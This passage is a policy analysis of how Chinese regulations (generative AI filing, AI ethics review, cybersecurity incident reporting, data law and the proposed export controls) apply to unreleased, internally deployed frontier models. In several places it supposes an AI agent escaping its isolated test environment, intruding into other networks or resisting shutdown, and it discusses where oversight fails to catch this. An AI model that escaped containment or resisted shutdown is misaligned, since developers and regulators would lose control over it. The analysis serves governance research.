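The assessment focuses on the version that the company wants to launch but also covers some of that version's history. Under the 2025 standard, an assessor checks where the training data came from, how the company filtered it and how the company trained its data labellers. The company must make the safety of generated content one of its main measures of quality during training. It also needs records of the model's safety training, the resulting test scores and its searches for backdoors.

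An assessor could learn from these records that an earlier version gave worse answers and that the company retrained it, but would learn much less than by examining that version directly. The company doesn't have to preserve each version for testing or notify anyone when a training run begins. If an agent broke out of its test environment during training, the standard wouldn't require the company to mention it in the assessment.

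Regulators learn even less about internal variants. The standard does not require a company to list other versions of the model, such as a "helpful-only" one, or to report what employees do with the model, how many of them use it or whether it can change the company's code. The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, so it does not cover internal versions.

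The Hangzhou company in the earlier example gave an unrestricted model to 3,000 engineers in April and planned a public launch in November. If filing took two months, the company would submit its application around September. Officials would then see a restricted version that had passed the content tests, along with records of its training data. They would not necessarily learn that the engineers had been using the unrestricted version for five months, or that it was helping to build its successor.

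This kind of information isn't difficult to collect. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for AI projects on campus, covers models in development and testing as well as those already in service. Project leaders state whether the users are the developers alone, the department, the whole university or the public. They also give the expected release date, the approximate number of users and whether the model is for use in critical infrastructure or automatic control. The form is an internal university record rather than a state filing, but most of its questions would work equally well in a company.

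### When a changed model needs a new filing

Developers keep changing models after launch, so regulators may learn little about the current model from an old approval. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers to modify their filings under the older algorithm rules, but the Measures do not define which changes to a model require this. They set no threshold based on computing power, test scores or new abilities.

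The standards put most of the responsibility on the company. TC260-003 requires it to have a procedure for repeating the in-house safety assessment after "important" updates and upgrades. The 2025 standard keeps that requirement and adds that an assessor should find a record of a new assessment after each important update. Neither document defines "important", and neither requires the company to send the new results to the CAC every time.

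A company that replaces its whole model has clearly made an important update. It is less clear whether keeping the same model but letting it browse the web, run code or work for longer without supervision also counts. These changes could make the system much more dangerous while barely affecting its answers to the test questions.

Published changes to filings seem rare. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, only one service changed its filing information in September and October 2026, although more than 1,100 were already listed at the start of September. The announcement gives no details of the change, which could have been as minor as a new name. Companies may also file a new model separately, in which case it would be counted among the 133 new filings. Even so, it is unlikely that only one listed service altered its model in two months, so many updates probably stay in the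 companies' own records.

In its introduction to the translated 2025 standard, CSET says it is unclear how far authorities can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. A filing number is therefore good evidence that some version of a model passed, but weaker evidence about the version running today.

### What inspectors can demand

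After launch, officials can find out more under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to cooperate when a department inspects a generative AI service within its area of responsibility. Inspectors can ask about the algorithms, where the training data came from, what types of data the provider used and how it labelled them. The provider must also give "necessary" technical, data and other assistance.

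The word "necessary" in Article 19 could cover a great deal. An inspector investigating a harmful answer might reasonably ask for test logs or an earlier version of the model to compare with the current one. But the inspection has to concern a public service, and the article does not mention model weights, staff access or unreleased systems.

Inspectors might still discover an unreleased model indirectly. Developers sometimes train a small public model on answers written by a larger internal one, a technique called distillation. The 2025 standard treats data that a company produces itself as training data and requires records of its collection. An inspector who asked where the public model's data came from could therefore learn that the larger model exists. Whether the inspector could then test the larger model would depend on how broadly officials interpret "necessary" assistance, and the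 company would have good grounds to object.

Article 19 also requires inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, so officials may have looked at some internal models without the public knowing. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that they have not. Outsiders also cannot assume that officials have inspected a developer's internal models just because they have inspected its public service.

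The penalties also focus on services. Article 21 first applies the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set none, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. A suspension would take the chatbot away from the public, but it would not by itself stop a training run or end the engineers' access to the model.

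### Whether China already has a release gate

The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) expresses a hopeful view of this system. "Mythos" refers to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. The argument is that if a Chinese developer built a similar model, the government would not need a new institution, because filing already gives the CAC a chance to block its public release.

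This argument has considerable merit. The CAC has reviewed more than a thousand services, and developers are used to waiting for its decision. Distributors can also help enforce the rules. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. 解 and 赵 quote the store's explanation that the apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China. A developer that skipped filing could lose access to a large part of its market in the same way.

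Officials could also build on existing rules and procedures to test for dangerous abilities. Article 16 of the Interim Measures directs departments to write rules or guidelines for different types and grades of service. TC260 already publishes detailed test methods, and companies are supposed to update their question banks every month. Testing whether an agent can break into a network would take more expertise than marking answers to a questionnaire, but the CAC could add the test to a procedure it already has.

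Under the current rules, the filing process might not identify the danger of a model like Mythos Preview even at public launch. The CAC's tests would measure how the model handles political content and discrimination, and a very capable hacking model could do well on both. A specialised security tool might not need to file at all if it had no obvious power to influence public opinion. The CAC could still refuse a model it considered dangerous, but it would get little warning from the standard filing tests.

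Timing is a harder problem because better tests at launch would not fix it. By the time a company applies, its staff may have used the model for months, thieves may have copied the weights, and the model may have helped train its successor. Expecting to file does influence how companies train their models to some extent, but this mostly affects content, and the influence is weakest for research prototypes that a company never expects to launch.

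Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with chosen partners because of its hacking abilities. A Chinese developer that did the same might never have to file its model with the CAC. Companies are more likely to hold back models they believe are dangerous, so the CAC is less likely to see those models.

Even if the CAC rejected a model as too dangerous for the public, the Interim Measures would not require the developer to delete it, secure its weights or stop using it internally.

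## Putting AI development through ethics review

China's ethics review rules apply to research and development, so they can cover a model that its developer never releases. A science and technology ethics committee examines a project before the work begins and can refuse to approve it. The committee usually belongs to the company, university or institute proposing the project.

In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general rules covering every field, the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies, including the CAC, added interim measures on the ethics review of AI research and development. Zhu (2026) describes these in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* as the country's first dedicated rules on the subject. The 2026 measures adapt the review procedure to AI, and the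 2023 measures apply to anything they do not cover.

### Which organisations and projects the rules cover

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an unofficial translation with commentary, says the 2026 ethics measures cover AI "scientific research, technological development, and other activities" within China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The measures apply whether or not the public will ever use the result, and they have no equivalent of the exclusion in Article 2 of the generative AI rules. A Chinese laboratory that builds a model only for customers abroad is also covered, because the research happens in China.

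The measures probably cover commercial training, although the phrase "science and technology activities" may sound academic. They name companies among the bodies responsible for review, and applicants state on the application form what products the project will lead to. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes the rules as binding on technology companies that create algorithms, models and systems. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a national expert committee, also counts product development as part of AI research and development.

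A developer has a better chance of avoiding review by deciding that its project poses no ethical risk. Under the 2023 ethics measures, the organisation assesses the risk itself, using a method that its own committee writes, and applies for review only if it finds that the project is within scope. A company could conclude that a model for writing software threatens neither human dignity nor public order, and it would not have to send that conclusion to any authority. The measures also don't define what counts as a single project, so one application might cover a training run or a whole family of models.

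**Internal deployment** falls less clearly within the scope of ethics review than training does. The 2021 norms treat research and development, supply, and use as separate activities, and the 2026 ethics measures name only research and development. The measures also cover "other activities", which could include use, but only if officials read the phrase broadly. Some local guidance is clearer. In December 2024, Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued guidelines that list the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities needing review, but they apply only within that city.

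The national measures apply most clearly when engineers use a model to design experiments or train its successor, because that work is research and development, whatever one calls the tool. This is also the internal use that most worries AI safety researchers. The argument for review is much weaker when the finance department uses the same model to draft reports.

### Who must have a committee

The 2023 ethics measures require any organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to have an ethics committee if its research touches an "ethically sensitive" field, a term the measures don't define. The English wording is from Jiang (2023), *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. Some developers had acted earlier. The law firm Han Kun wrote in April 2023 that many AI companies were already setting up ethics committees voluntarily.

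The 2026 ethics measures look stricter. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points out that the draft asked organisations to form an AI ethics committee "where conditions permit", and that the final text dropped those words. Geopolitechs concludes that every company developing AI must now have a committee. But the duty still refers to the 2023 article about sensitive fields, so a company could argue that it applies only in those fields.

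The company would gain little by winning that argument, because an organisation without a suitable committee must send its covered projects to an outside ethics review and service centre. Local authorities and ministries can set up these centres, which employ their own reviewers.

A committee needs at least seven members, and at least five must attend a meeting. The members must include both men and women, and specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, mistakenly gives the minimum membership as five.

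Some committee members must also come from outside the organisation, but there is no minimum share. On a literal reading, six employees and one outsider would be enough. The company has to provide staff, an office and a budget, and take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently. The 2023 ethics measures add conflict-of-interest rules, but they don't bar employees from reviewing their employer's most valuable project.

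### From application to follow-up review

The project leader applies to the committee with a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The plan has to describe:

- the purpose of the research, the people involved and the source of funding
- how the algorithm works, and where the training data comes from
- how the team will test and evaluate the system
- the products it expects to make, and who is likely to use them

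The risk assessment must come with arrangements for monitoring, prevention and emergencies. The committee therefore learns considerably more about a model's early development than officials do from filing, and learns it before training instead of after. The form doesn't cover the amount of computing power, the security of the weights or the number of staff who will use the model.

The committee then considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For well-being, it asks whether the project has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. Fairness includes the choice of training data and the prevention of "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that drives delivery workers too hard. Accountability requires logs that record what happened to the data, model and system at each stage.

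Of the review criteria, controllability matters most for a powerful unreleased model. The committee has to consider whether the system would withstand extreme situations and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the developer has a plan for monitoring and emergencies. These questions would let a capable reviewer ask what would happen if an agent escaped from its test environment. But the measures set no test or pass mark, so a less capable reviewer could accept a paragraph promising human oversight.

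| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any covered project without a reason for another route | A meeting of at least five committee members | 30 days from acceptance |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up without major changes | At least two committee members | 30 days from acceptance |
| Emergency | Public emergencies and other urgent situations | The committee, with relevant specialists | 72 hours |

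The committee can extend the 30 days in complicated cases. It may approve the project, reject it, or require changes and another review, according to an official explanation by MIIT's science and technology department. Geopolitechs' translation calls the third option "approval after modification", which would let a project proceed without another review. Two-thirds of the members present must agree, so two votes against would block approval at a meeting of five. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

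The simplified route could matter a lot for frontier models, since developers often build a new version by continuing to train an old one. If the company calls the new version a small change that doesn't worsen the balance of risk and benefit, two committee members can approve it. They must pass it to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse. Under the measures, a large rise in capability does not automatically count as a major change.

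Follow-up reviews normally happen at least once every 12 months, and the committee can suspend or end a project. If the Hangzhou company in the earlier example gets its approval on 1 January and starts training, its first follow-up review might not happen until the following January. By then the company would have given the unrestricted model to 3,000 engineers in April, shared it with partners in June and launched a public version in November.

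The project leader must report changes in risk sooner than that, but can only report changes they recognise. The approved plan is a firmer check, because the 2023 ethics measures prohibit going beyond what the committee approved. Giving a model to thousands of engineers could break the rules if the company applied only to train and test it, but probably wouldn't if the application mentioned "internal research use" in general terms.

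### Projects that need a second review

Some projects need approval from outside experts as well as the committee. The 2026 ethics measures list the development of:

1. systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
2. models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

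All three AI entries come almost unchanged from the 2023 list of seven items, whose other items concern biology and brain implants. Officials therefore wrote the AI entries before agents could do days of software work on their own. MIIT and the science ministry can change the list without rewriting the measures.

After the committee gives its initial approval, companies controlled by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, and most private developers apply to their provincial authority. The ministry or authority appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, normally within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and follow-up reviews happen at least every six months.

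Training a general-purpose frontier model probably belongs in the second category. A model that can write persuasively for millions of people can clearly influence opinion, and the list refers to developing such models rather than offering them to the public. A company could argue that a model kept on its own servers can't mobilise anyone. That argument is stronger for an experimental coding model than for a model the company hopes to turn into a chatbot.

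The third category might cover an autonomous agent, depending on where it works. A model that controls medical equipment fits easily. One that searches real networks for weaknesses might also fit, if officials take "safety" to include security. An agent that edits training code inside the company is a more doubtful case, because officials would have to treat the company's own computers as a dangerous setting. The list doesn't include internal deployment as such, hacking ability, help with biological weapons or the automation of AI research.

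The first category seems least relevant to a frontier model, unless the developer connects it to something like a brain implant.

Article 26 lets a project skip the second review if it is already subject to registration, filing or another approval that includes ethical requirements. Examples include generative AI services. MIIT's science and technology department presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. But filing happens when a model is nearly ready for launch. If a developer can rely on a filing it intends to make months later, the state loses its chance to review the project before training.

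The measures don't specify whether a future filing counts. A model that the company doesn't plan to launch has no filing, so in principle it should face the second review if it is on the list. That would make the rules stricter for a secret model than for a chatbot, but only if the company recognised that its model was on the list.

### What the state learns

The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the national registration platform for ethics review. An organisation that sets up an ethics committee must register the committee's members, charter and working rules there within 30 days. It must also register each project on the second-review list within 30 days of the project's approval, including the project plan and the results of both reviews.

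By 31 March each year, the organisation submits a report on its committee's work and another on its listed projects. An unlisted project doesn't need its own entry, so an official might learn of it only if the committee chose to describe it in the annual report. The state could therefore know that a developer has a committee without knowing which models it has approved.

A second review would reveal much more, because the expert panel receives the original application, including the explanation of the algorithm, the data sources and the planned tests, and can question the developer. If a frontier model went through this process, people chosen by the government would learn about it before training or early in development. But the panel's job is to judge whether the committee's initial opinion was lawful and reasonable. The measures don't give the panel the weights, access to the model or a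 right to run its own tests.

The platform serves the science ministry, other ministries and provincial authorities, and the 2026 ethics measures require the science ministry and relevant departments to share registration data. The CAC publishes its list of filed services, but the measures don't provide for publishing the platform's records, so outsiders can't use the platform to check whether a particular model passed.

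Officials may also learn of violations from a company's employees. Under the 2023 ethics measures, anyone can complain about a violation to the organisation or the authorities, and the 2026 measures require both to maintain channels for such complaints. For an unreleased model, an employee's complaint could be the only warning. The measures don't set out any protection for employees who complain.

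### Penalties and early practice

The 2026 ethics measures prohibit starting a covered project without approval, obtaining approval by fraud, exceeding its terms or obstructing a review. SESEC notes that the measures contain no fines. They refer instead to penalties in four statutes. Three of these deal with cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so a company that skipped review but leaked nothing would most naturally face penalties under the other one, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

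The organisation also has first responsibility for investigating suspected violations within it. If the organisation itself or its head is the suspect, a higher authority investigates instead. If a private laboratory has no higher authority, the provincial science department investigates.

In published accounts, officials applying the 2026 measures are mostly building the review system, not punishing companies. In May, MIIT announced a pilot in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists the pilot's tasks, which include refining provincial rules, establishing committees and carrying out reviews. The risks it mentions are algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI, neither of which relates especially to unreleased frontier models.

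The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, and each province nominated one or two cities. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews in that time and use the results to help update the list of high-risk activities. Three is a low target for a province with many AI companies, which suggests that the second review was still new to the officials in charge of it. Cities also had to build a database of risk cases and submit final reports.

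According to The Beijing News, MIIT confirmed on 26 August that it was organising ethics reviews in several cities. This shows that the procedure is in use, but not that any committee has stopped a training run or any panel has examined a frontier model.

### How close this comes to overseeing unreleased models

Of the rules discussed so far, ethics review comes closest to legal oversight of an unreleased model. It starts with development, applies to companies and allows a committee to stop the work. Han Kun (2026) describes the new measures as turning ethical principles into a procedural requirement that companies can carry out and others can check. The generative AI rules contain nothing comparable for a model that stays inside the company.

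For an unlisted project, the company's own committee approves the work and checks on it later, and the government may receive little more than an annual report. Geopolitechs compares the system with the regulation of medicines because projects need approval first and monitoring afterwards, but this overstates the state's role. The comparison fits the second review better, though even there the experts examine a file rather than the model.

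A company committee can still be useful because its members can see confidential plans and are more likely than a distant official to understand what the engineers are building. But its independence is harder to trust when refusing approval could mean losing the company's leading product. Its members may also lack the necessary expertise. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the competence of review committees varies widely between institutions. Liu was speaking about medicine, where such committees have more experience, so the problem may well be worse in AI.

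Chinese officials use "ethics" to cover more than privacy and discrimination, so the breadth of the ethical criteria is less of a weakness than it first appears. In April 2025, the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under MIIT, listed loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI. A committee would be well within its role to ask about an agent resisting shutdown.

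The lack of capability thresholds matters more. The measures set no hacking-test score or amount of computing power that would automatically require outside expert review or a pause by the developer. Two committees could review equally dangerous models under the same six headings and reach opposite but defensible decisions. Standards may reduce such differences. AI Safety in China reports that two state-linked institutes plan standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, and it expects these to determine much of the measures' effect.

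Officials have already written more precise guidance for particular fields. 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, describes guidelines for medical imaging research that call for developers to repeat their tests across different machines, hospitals and groups of patients. The guidelines apply from basic algorithm research onward, so they also cover a hospital's unreleased prototype.

The science ministry's guidelines on intelligent robots, published on 30 November 2026, address risks closer to those of a frontier model. China Central Television reports that developers should keep robots under effective human supervision and be able to pause or stop them. If a robot keeps learning and adapting its behaviour, developers should monitor whether that learning weakens supervision, set limits on the robot's authority and decide where a person must confirm its actions. A committee could ask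 the same of the developer of a software agent that trains other models, but the guidelines are about robots, so that developer has no specific duty to comply.

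## Applying security and export law to an unreleased model

Several general Chinese laws apply to an AI developer because it runs computers, holds data or sends technology abroad. None of them exempts a model that the public can't use, so a company has legal duties for an in-house model even when the generative AI rules don't apply. Most of these duties protect networks, personal information and technology that the state wants to keep in China, and few concern what the model itself can do.

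### The Cybersecurity Law and its AI clause

The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017 and binds "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and the companies that provide services over them. The law's definition of a network covers almost any system of connected computers that handles information, including a training cluster with no outside users.

A network operator must guard its network against intrusion and malicious software, keep network logs for at least six months and prepare an emergency plan. It must also give technical support to the police and state security bodies when they protect national security or investigate crimes. This duty to assist may be the most direct legal route to an unreleased model. Officers investigating a break-in could ask for the logs of an internal test, or for help from the engineers who ran it, without first showing that the model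 served the public. But they would need a reason to investigate, because the law doesn't require a company to announce that it has trained a new model.

The logs the law requires might not help them much either. These cover how the network runs and security events on it, so they would probably show that an agent had connected to an outside server, but not necessarily which commands it ran or what it was trying to do.

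The AI clause, Article 20, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". Zou, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026) that the clause builds security into the whole process of innovation and development, which would include training. Zou is right about the clause's ambition, but the clause describes only what the state will do and contains no duty that a developer could breach. AI Safety in China points out that it is in the law's chapter on support and promotion.

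### Training data, personal information and model weights

The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to anyone who processes data in China. Processing includes collecting, storing and using data, so the law covers a training run from its first day. The developer must have a security system covering the whole process, train its staff, monitor risks and report data security incidents to the authorities. If it holds "important data", a category that regions and ministries define in their own catalogues, it must also name someone responsible for data security and send regular risk assessments to the government.

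The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Read literally, that definition covers a file of model weights, so the developer would have a legal duty to protect the weights and report their theft. The weights of a frontier model are also an obvious candidate for "important data". The developer would then have to report regularly to officials about an unreleased model, but only if a catalogue of important data included weights.

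The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies to any organisation that decides why and how to process information about people. The organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, must assess the effects beforehand if the information is sensitive, and must notify the authorities of a leak. These duties apply when a company trains a model on users' messages and when an employee gives customer records to the finished model, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. However, a model trained mainly on computer code might contain very little personal information, so its developer could comply fully with this law even if the model were extremely good at hacking.

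The State Council's regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, specifically mention AI training. But they direct providers of generative AI services to manage the security of their training data, so the duty again depends on whether a developer provides a service.

A newer proposal is less clearly tied to services. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, the government's data policy agency, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. Xinhua reports that the draft's twelve measures call for the orderly and lawful use of data in training and inference (running a finished model). They would also set up a mechanism for controlling risks in the output of AI companies' systems. Even in final form, the opinions would not bind developers directly.

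### An agent that leaves its test environment

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents could cover an escaped AI agent, but whether a company must report depends on how much damage the agent does. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, an ordinary company must tell its provincial CAC office within four hours about an incident graded "relatively major" or worse. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it leaks the personal information of at least a million people or causes a direct loss of at least 5 million yuan.

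The measures define an incident broadly. An attack, a human action, or a software flaw or fault can cause one, but it must harm a network or its data in a way that also affects the state, society or the economy. The definition doesn't exclude AI systems or private networks. Suppose the Hangzhou company from the earlier example is testing its unrestricted model and an agent gets out of the isolated environment.

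If the agent reaches a few other machines inside the company before engineers stop it, the harm is probably too small to report. The CAC would then not learn about the near miss, even though near misses are some of the most useful evidence a safety regulator could have. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, followed weeks of warning signs.

If the agent breaks into another company's systems, that company must report the incident if the losses are large enough. It may not know whose agent was responsible. The developer's duty to report is less certain, because its own network may be unharmed. One could argue that it should report because a fault in its software caused the incident. But the Cybersecurity Law prohibits intruding into other people's networks, so reporting the incident might expose the developer to punishment.

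TC260 released more specific guidelines on AI emergencies in September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines sort incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. They describe real-time monitoring of system traffic and a model's inputs, outputs and parameters, along with response teams, drills and a review after each incident. A developer that did all this during internal testing would have a good chance of catching an escaping agent.

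The guidelines are voluntary, however, and meant for AI service providers. Their cyberattack category covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model. Their closest example to an attack by a model is an AI sharing hacking techniques, and they don't mention loss of control. The company could use them to plan for an escape, but they don't include a grade for an intrusion by its own agent.

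### Models used inside government offices

The Chinese government has written much fuller guidance for AI that its own staff use. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the internet regulator (CAC) and the national planning commission (NDRC), apply to government departments at every level. The 13 uses they list include public services, such as answering questions about benefits, and internal work, such as drafting documents, assigning tasks or assessing policies.

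For common tasks, departments should adopt only market-tested models that have been through CAC filing. The office system may be invisible to the public, but the model underneath has usually passed the content tests already. For specialised work such as law enforcement or predicting market risks, departments may use their own data to train a separate model. That model could be non-public in the full sense, and the guidelines still call for controls on it:

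- The department tests the algorithm, outputs, settings, connected data and security weaknesses before launch, and fixes the problems it finds.
- Once the system is running, the department monitors it in real time, controls who has access, keeps logs and audits them regularly.
- It prepares an emergency plan and reports safety and security incidents under the relevant rules.
- Secrecy rules apply from the choice of a model through training and use to its retirement.

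Provinces should keep a single list of the computing resources, models and datasets within their government networks. County governments should in principle use the systems of higher-level governments and not build their own. If every department followed this advice, a provincial official could look up which models the province's offices use, but no comparable list exists for models inside private laboratories.

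The guidelines also limit AI to a "supportive" role in government and require departments to define the boundaries of its use. They encourage experiments with AI agents but set no special tests for them. The guidelines were written mainly to address false answers, leaked secrets and wasted money, so the tests they prescribe might not detect an agent that can break into networks.

The document has limited legal force. CAC and NDRC describe it as a work orientation and basic reference, though a department would find it hard to ignore two powerful central agencies. A private developer using its own model has no duty to follow it. Still, the document suggests that Chinese officials can regulate AI that is not offered to the public, since it already describes testing, logging and incident reporting for internal systems. In this case, the state uses the systems itself and can give orders to its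 own staff.

### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) keep the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part and need permission to export those in the restricted part.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), groups the AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 technologies are in biomedicine and solar power.

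The proposed export prohibitions include large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category under the Data Security Law, according to *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) from the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another example is high-performance agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministry also wants to prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

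The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, the ability that made Anthropic's Mythos Preview worrying. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the list also includes designs for certain AI chips. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, told the newspaper that "core" large models are in the prohibited category and "important" ones in the restricted category.

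An activity counts as an export if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. The ministry's spokesperson applied this test to several common ways of offering a model abroad.

| What a developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use it through an API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
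| Provides a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Installs it on servers abroad | Controlled |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Controlled, but qualifies for an automatic licence |

An automatic licence should be quick, since the spokesperson said it basically allows a company to export as soon as it reports. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

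These rules are stricter for unreleased models than for published ones, at least when they are exported. The public-domain exception covers weights that anyone can already download, but not a model that has never left the developer's servers. Sending a copy of that model's weights to a partner in Singapore would therefore need permission if the model met the criteria for a restricted model. The ministry says that most of the new entries include specific technical indicators, which should make it easier to judge whether a model meets the criteria than the category names alone would.

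The Hangzhou company could avoid the controls by giving the same partner online access, which would let the partner's staff use the model for months while the weights stayed in China. A Chinese version of Project Glasswing, with selected foreign companies connecting through an API, would apparently need no export licence for a restricted model. The spokesperson discussed online access only for restricted models, so it is unclear whether the same applies to prohibited ones.

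Purely domestic use isn't an export. The company could let all 3,000 engineers use the model, and use it to help train a successor, without involving the Ministry of Commerce. Even where export controls applied, regulators would learn little from them about a model's safety, because the controls concern where the technology goes and who receives it.

### Current legal status and the first registrations

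The catalogue changes are a proposal, but since 16 October companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the listed technologies. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and is separate from registration with the CAC.

MOFCOM requires registration when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the ownership or control of a foreign buyer. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The change-of-control rule reflects an April 2026 case in which, according to Compliance Week, the planning commission ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of the agent company Manus.

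The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then enters details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The main items in the announcement don't include hacking test results or a description of the model's safeguards. An official could learn from the form that an unreleased model exists, but would need to ask more questions to find out whether it was dangerous.

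DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first AI developers reported to have registered. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes the news to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account said on 22 October, six days after the duty began, that both companies had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. This timing is consistent with the ministry's promise of an easy procedure.

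ChinaTechNews also calls this an "approval", but the announcement only requires a company to register information before exporting and doesn't mention a decision by officials. The ChinaTechNews report is second-hand and doesn't identify the models. The registrations could cover models that were already public, ones awaiting release, or both, so they are not evidence that officials have examined an unreleased model.

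Public comments on the catalogue closed on 15 November. The official notice gives no date for the final version, but a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that it could come before 2027, with guidance to follow, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Until the ministries adopt the catalogue, its proposed bans and licences have no legal force of their own, but failing to register a covered export already breaks the rules.

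### The summer talks about unreleased models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a later Reuters story, lists Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) among the companies involved. This is the closest that any publicly known contact between officials and developers has come to direct government attention to unreleased models.

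The Financial Times published its own account on 21 July. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led the consultations and was asking AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the controls under consideration also covered training data and chip designs.

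Officials reportedly discussed a possible restriction with the companies and seem to have asked how one might work. Compliance Week likewise describes a meeting "about restricting overseas access", not an order to restrict it. It remains unconfirmed which unreleased models came up, how much the companies revealed about them and whether anyone agreed to keep a model from foreign users. It is also unconfirmed whether officials asked for safety tests or access to the models.

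In October the ministry's spokesperson partly confirmed the July reports, without mentioning them, by saying that the two ministries had listened fully to the views of major companies before publishing the draft. This makes it very credible that the consultations took place, but it doesn't confirm the detail about unreleased models, which matters most here.

The October proposal was also milder than the July reports had suggested. Officials had reportedly discussed limits on overseas "access", yet the draft doesn't restrict access through APIs and apps. The companies may have persuaded the ministry that such limits would drive away their foreign customers. Or the July reports may have used "access" loosely to mean transferring the technology. A third possibility is that officials still want to keep some unreleased models from foreigners and prefer to tell the developers privately. The first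 explanation seems most likely, given how much the rest of the draft accommodates companies, but the published evidence can't rule out the third.

### Reducing risk or protecting a national asset

The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Xinhua quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. The spokesperson also mentioned keeping AI under human control and preventing the spread of dangerous technology. AI safety researchers share these concerns, and the proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology follows directly from them.

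Other official and expert comments focus on keeping valuable technology in China. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gives the draft's aims as safeguarding national security, protecting core technologies and upholding trade rules. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, told Global Times that updating the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" certain cutting-edge technologies. The draft also lists AI alongside methods for making solar cells, which raise no concerns about loss of human control.

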